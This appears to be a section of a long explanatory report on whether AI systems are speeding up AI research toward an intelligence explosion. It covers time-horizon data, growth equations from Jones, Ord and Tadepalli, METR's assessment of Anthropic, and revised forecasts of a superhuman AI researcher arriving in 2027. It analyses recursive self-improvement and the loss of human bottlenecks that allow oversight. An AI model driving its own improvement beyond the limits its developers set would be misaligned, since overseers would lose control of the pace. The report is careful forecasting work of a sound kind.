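The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how far skill at coding carries over to judgement. If AI research needs both, whichever improves more slowly limits progress, just as the last few tasks that only people can do hold back an otherwise automated economy. Research output could then grow much more slowly than the coding time horizon, even if that doubles every 3.6 months. Nobody has yet measured a time horizon for choosing research directions, because that would require agreement on which choices were right.

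### Tasks inside AI companies

Records of AI's performance at work avoid the artificiality of tests. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

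Three days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to criticise forecasts based on time horizons. He compared horizons at 80 per cent success. For the companies' own models, he estimated METR-style horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very fast takeoff, implied horizons more than 110 times too long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required.

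His largest ratios come from an estimate that the most capable models on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. But METR's result in November was up to 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and a model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5, it was between a fifth and a sixth as long. If that ratio still holds, METR's measurements imply about 5 hours at 80 per cent, or about 25 times OpenAI's figure. That is still an enormous gap, but part of the larger gap he reports comes from the conversion from the index, not from METR's measurements.

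The gap is also smaller at a 50 per cent success rate. If agents complete 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, they should complete half of those lasting a little over two hours, which is roughly a twelfth of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the horizon is plainly much shorter on real work.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. If the success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, a rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent means that the 50 per cent horizon nearly quadrupled between March and October, doubling about every four months. That is close to METR's trend. The two results can both be true, because Naam looked at a shorter period and a higher success rate. The mix of tasks may also have changed. As the agents improved, researchers might have given them harder tasks, which would hide some of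 the progress, or learned to give them only the tasks they do well, which would exaggerate it.

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. If so, the size of his ratios would change, but OpenAI's own numbers would not. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he examined. He couldn't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

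The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that doesn't exist, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Even a small share of such tasks greatly shortens the 80 per cent horizon. Suppose 15 per cent of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent overall, an agent must complete 94 per cent of the possible ones. Based on GPT-5's curve, its 80 per cent horizon would fall from 25 minutes to under 5, but its 50 per cent horizon only from 137 to about 90. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80 per cent horizon would be zero for any agent.

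OpenAI's data fit this objection. The 50 per cent horizon is about eleven times the 80 per cent one, compared with five or six times for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Agents evidently fail some short tasks in real work for reasons other than length. Some requests may be impossible, but trouble with vague instructions or unfamiliarity with the company's code would produce the same pattern, and those are real weaknesses in an agent. A fair comparison would need a sample of tasks that human colleagues had also tried from the same instructions.

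### How a horizon could become infinite

Time horizons can grow faster than any exponential without an extraordinary change in intelligence. Suppose that for each hour a task would take a human, an agent has a fixed chance, s, of making a mistake it never repairs. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is (1 − s)ᵗ, and its 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69 ÷ s hours.

| Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | 50% time horizon |
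|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours |
| 1% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 693 hours |
| 0 | infinite |

If developers halve s at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If they instead lower it by a fixed amount each time, the growth is hyperbolic. For example, if s starts at 10 per cent and falls by a steady two percentage points a year, it reaches zero after five years. The horizon grows from 7 hours to 9, 12, 17 and 35 over the first four years and becomes infinite in the fifth.

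An infinite horizon of this kind would mean perfect reliability on one sort of task. The agent may still make mistakes, as long as it always finds and corrects them before the end. For an infinite 50 per cent horizon, it doesn't need to succeed every time. If it misunderstands three tasks in ten at the outset and completes all the others, however long they are, its 50 per cent horizon is infinite and its 80 per cent horizon is zero.

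Ordinary computers already have a practically unlimited time horizon for addition. A person would need decades to add a billion numbers, and a cheap laptop does it in seconds with almost no chance of error. An AI agent could reach the same point in writing software to a clear specification and still be poor at deciding which software to write.

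## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

A large part of AI research is programming, so AI agents can help with it before they are good at deciding what to study. Recursive self-improvement can therefore begin early and speed up progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each further improvement takes more work. Economists have built mathematical models to work out which effect is stronger.

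### The research-feedback equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.3, that percentage falls by about a fifth each time A doubles.

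With a constant number of researchers and any β above 0, growth is slower than exponential. In Kremer's model of population, better technology led to more people and so to more inventors. AI could close the loop more directly, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. The workforce L is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L, holding C fixed and collecting the constants into k gives

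dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law from the start of the report, with exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when r is above 1, that is, when λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2^β.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, β is 0.3, k is 0.69 a year and A starts at 1. The solution is

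A = (1 − 0.138t)^(−5)

which reaches infinity after about 7 years. Swapping the two values, so that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, gives

A = (1 + 0.138t)^5

which never does. The middle column of the table shows the exponential that lies between them.

| Years | λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | λ = β | λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 349 | 32 | 14 |
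| 7 | 22 million | 125 | 29 |

After one year the highest value is only 10 per cent above the lowest. After five years it is 25 times as high.

Ord points out that this equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers rather than growing intelligence. He sees it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer.

### What the estimates show

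λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the equation above, this number equals λ ÷ β, so growth is singular if the ratio is more than 1. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

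Ratios within that interval lead to very different outcomes. If λ stays at 0.5 and k at 0.69, A reaches infinity in just under 5 years with a ratio of 2.52. With a ratio of 1.07 it takes about 44 years, and some physical limit would almost certainly have taken effect by then, so a ratio just above the threshold does not indicate a fast takeoff. With a ratio of 0.45, A grows about 15-fold in the first ten years, compared with about a thousandfold for an exponential.

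### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the rest, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another.

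The table applies his formula, using the same degree of substitution between tasks as his estimates. It gives total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

An explosion needs AI to become both more efficient and able to do more tasks. If half the tasks still need people, going from ten times as much AI labour as human labour to a hundred times as much raises output by barely a quarter. If AI can do every task but its labour stays at ten times human labour, output can't exceed 11 times what people would produce alone, because the same computers have to cover more work.

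Tadepalli estimated how fast capability grows by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long different tasks take people. This gave him how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. He estimated capability returns, which must also be above 1 for an explosion, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He then ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent of the simulations, and an explosion followed in 49 per cent.

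The near-even odds mostly reflect poor data on efficiency. Published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of about ten. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of runs in the fifth with the fastest. The capability estimate is also uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, and METR's own tasks stop at about 30 hours. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that developers need for experiments and for training new models, so the 49 per cent is the chance that AI labour could sustain an explosion if nothing else limited progress.

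### Why the length of the loop matters

In all these equations, an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that if it is fixed, growth can be super-exponential but can never reach infinity in a finite time.

If an AI system's level A follows the equation dA/dt = A² and starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gain instead arrives only once a year, so that each year's system adds A² to the current level, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The yearly growth factor rises without limit, so A eventually outpaces every exponential. But A stays finite after any number of years, because it takes only one step a year and each step adds a finite amount.

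Smooth equations rarely produce growth that is super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time (dA/dt = A × log A is an exception). Ord finds that such growth becomes the normal case once each round of AI improving AI research takes time.

For growth to be singular, infinitely many trips have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the trips take ten years in total. If the second trip instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total has no limit, and A stays finite at every date. The gain on each trip matters much less. In the ten-year case, A reaches infinity even if each trip adds only one unit.

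Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example that runs from 1 to 3,263,442, the doubling time keeps falling even though every generation takes exactly a year. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to under four therefore doesn't show that developers are completing the loop faster, because they may instead be gaining more each time.

### Solomonoff's doublings

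In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose generation time does shrink. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years while people do the research, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over. Each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Together they take 4 years, at the end of which computers are infinitely fast.

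No factory could retool in a fraction of a second, so suppose that each doubling of computer speed takes at least a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so by month 46.5 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would take about three weeks without this limit, but it takes a month, as does every later one. Growth is then exponential, at 4,096-fold a year, and after a year of it computers are about 131,000 times as fast as at the start.

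A minimum doubling time keeps growth from becoming infinite in finite time, and its length determines how fast the takeoff is. If a doubling could never take less than six months, growth would become exponential at month 36, at a rate of only fourfold a year.

The minimum time for a round of improvement varies widely across AI research. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, developing better ways of training a model takes months, and improving the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds. But the fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so they would probably stop producing improvements soon if the model itself stayed the same.

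Developers can also set a minimum time between rounds of self-improvement. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If that meant one round every two weeks, a gain of 10 per cent per round would still compound to nearly twelvefold growth in a year.

### From slow exponential to S-curve

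Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a floor before AI reaches its ceiling. If each trip also multiplies ability by roughly the same factor, he expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of it, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
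4. Ability approaches its ceiling, and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

People who argue for an exponential, an accelerating curve or an S-curve could each be right about a different period. On a chart covering a long enough time, the second phase would look like one of Hanson's jumps from a slower growth mode to a faster one.

People living through these phases would find it hard to tell which comes next. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. This growth is super-exponential, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure never reaches infinity in finite time. A forecaster using only the power law would wrongly conclude that it does. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the gains and the generation time, so Ord warns that measurements over a limited period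 can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He would still count returns above 1 as some evidence for one, but Tadepalli's 1.07 is very near that threshold, where rough measurements are least useful.

Ord suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report their generation times, both for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures would at least show how much further the loop could shorten before reaching an obvious minimum.

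### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

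The public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was.

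Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations for Anthropic's sudden progress. The company might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power on one model. Its models might have learned general skills that help on many tests. Or AI might have made its researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this at the time.

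Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR has since become confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

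Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence. They found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

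A doubling of the pace is what one would expect early in Ord's second phase, but also from a tool that makes researchers more productive once and then stops improving. With such a tool, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. The research-feedback equation can't yet be used to distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that AI does all the research, and people still do a good deal of it at Anthropic. The doubling therefore doesn't measure λ or β. Compounding would show up as a second rise in the pace that growth in computing power and staff couldn't explain.

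### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. With other plausible shares, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as before. Because METR's figures are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

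Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments use computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, as it does when λ is 0.5. Doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total at ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

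Thomas Kwa's estimate, based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026, is much lower. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has raised code output eightfold, then by the same square-root rule the researcher is about 2.8 times as productive. The true gain is smaller if AI-written code is longer or less useful than the code people wrote before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

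The two figures imply very different rates of progress. With 2.8 times the labour, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and computing power previously contributed equally to progress, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic's models have improved since the spring, which may explain part of the gap between 2.8 and twelve. But the figure of twelve also depends on people's impressions of how much a tool speeds them up, and people judge this poorly.

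### The revised forecasts

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

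Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focus on the arrival of the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

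Their starting point is that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what METR's doubling and 80 per cent imply. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

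The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures. Discarding the simulations that don't fit works only if the model is right apart from its settings, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't been able to establish why it went wrong. If the speed-up due to AI were 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, their August forecast would need much less revision. The November forecast is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it depends mostly on one estimate that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can fully check.

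### Objections and replies

In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion was imminent. Diminishing returns are central to the sceptics' case. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and can't repeat them.

An explosion is still possible even if ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort for computer chips, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of transistors. If chips could have supplied their own researchers, that return would have been well above the threshold of 1, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The true return on research was lower,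 because increasingly expensive factories also contributed. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to keep AI's returns below 1. This is possible, since Tadepalli's interval extends well below that threshold.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different objection, that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. He was responding to an Anthropic chart that shows AI doing a growing share of the company's research tasks. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

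How much this slows a takeoff depends on how much of a project's time goes to the work in between, which AI doesn't speed up. If that work takes up a tenth of the time, AI can make the project at most ten times as fast, which rules out an explosion but still allows a decade of progress in a year. The tasks left to people limit output in a mostly automated economy in the same way. Narayanan hopes some human bottleneck remains, because it gives people the chance to oversee what AI does.

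He also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. METR's assessment answers part of the objection because it measured how good Anthropic's models were, not how busy its staff were. But the tests mostly had clear answers, and a company could do well on such tests for some time while its range of ideas narrowed.

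Computing power for experiments may limit research more than human attention does. Under the square-root rule, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast unless computing power grows too. If every new idea needs a large training run before anyone can tell whether it works, extra labour may not help at all. The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Lifland and colleagues base one of their forecasts on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is the part of the report sceptics would most need to see.

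Others doubt the acceleration because they don't see it in their own work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses a reader who uses AI all day in his job and sees no such acceleration there. Patel takes the report seriously because he has long argued that the models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result. Both men could be right, since AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and AI research involves more of that work than most jobs do.
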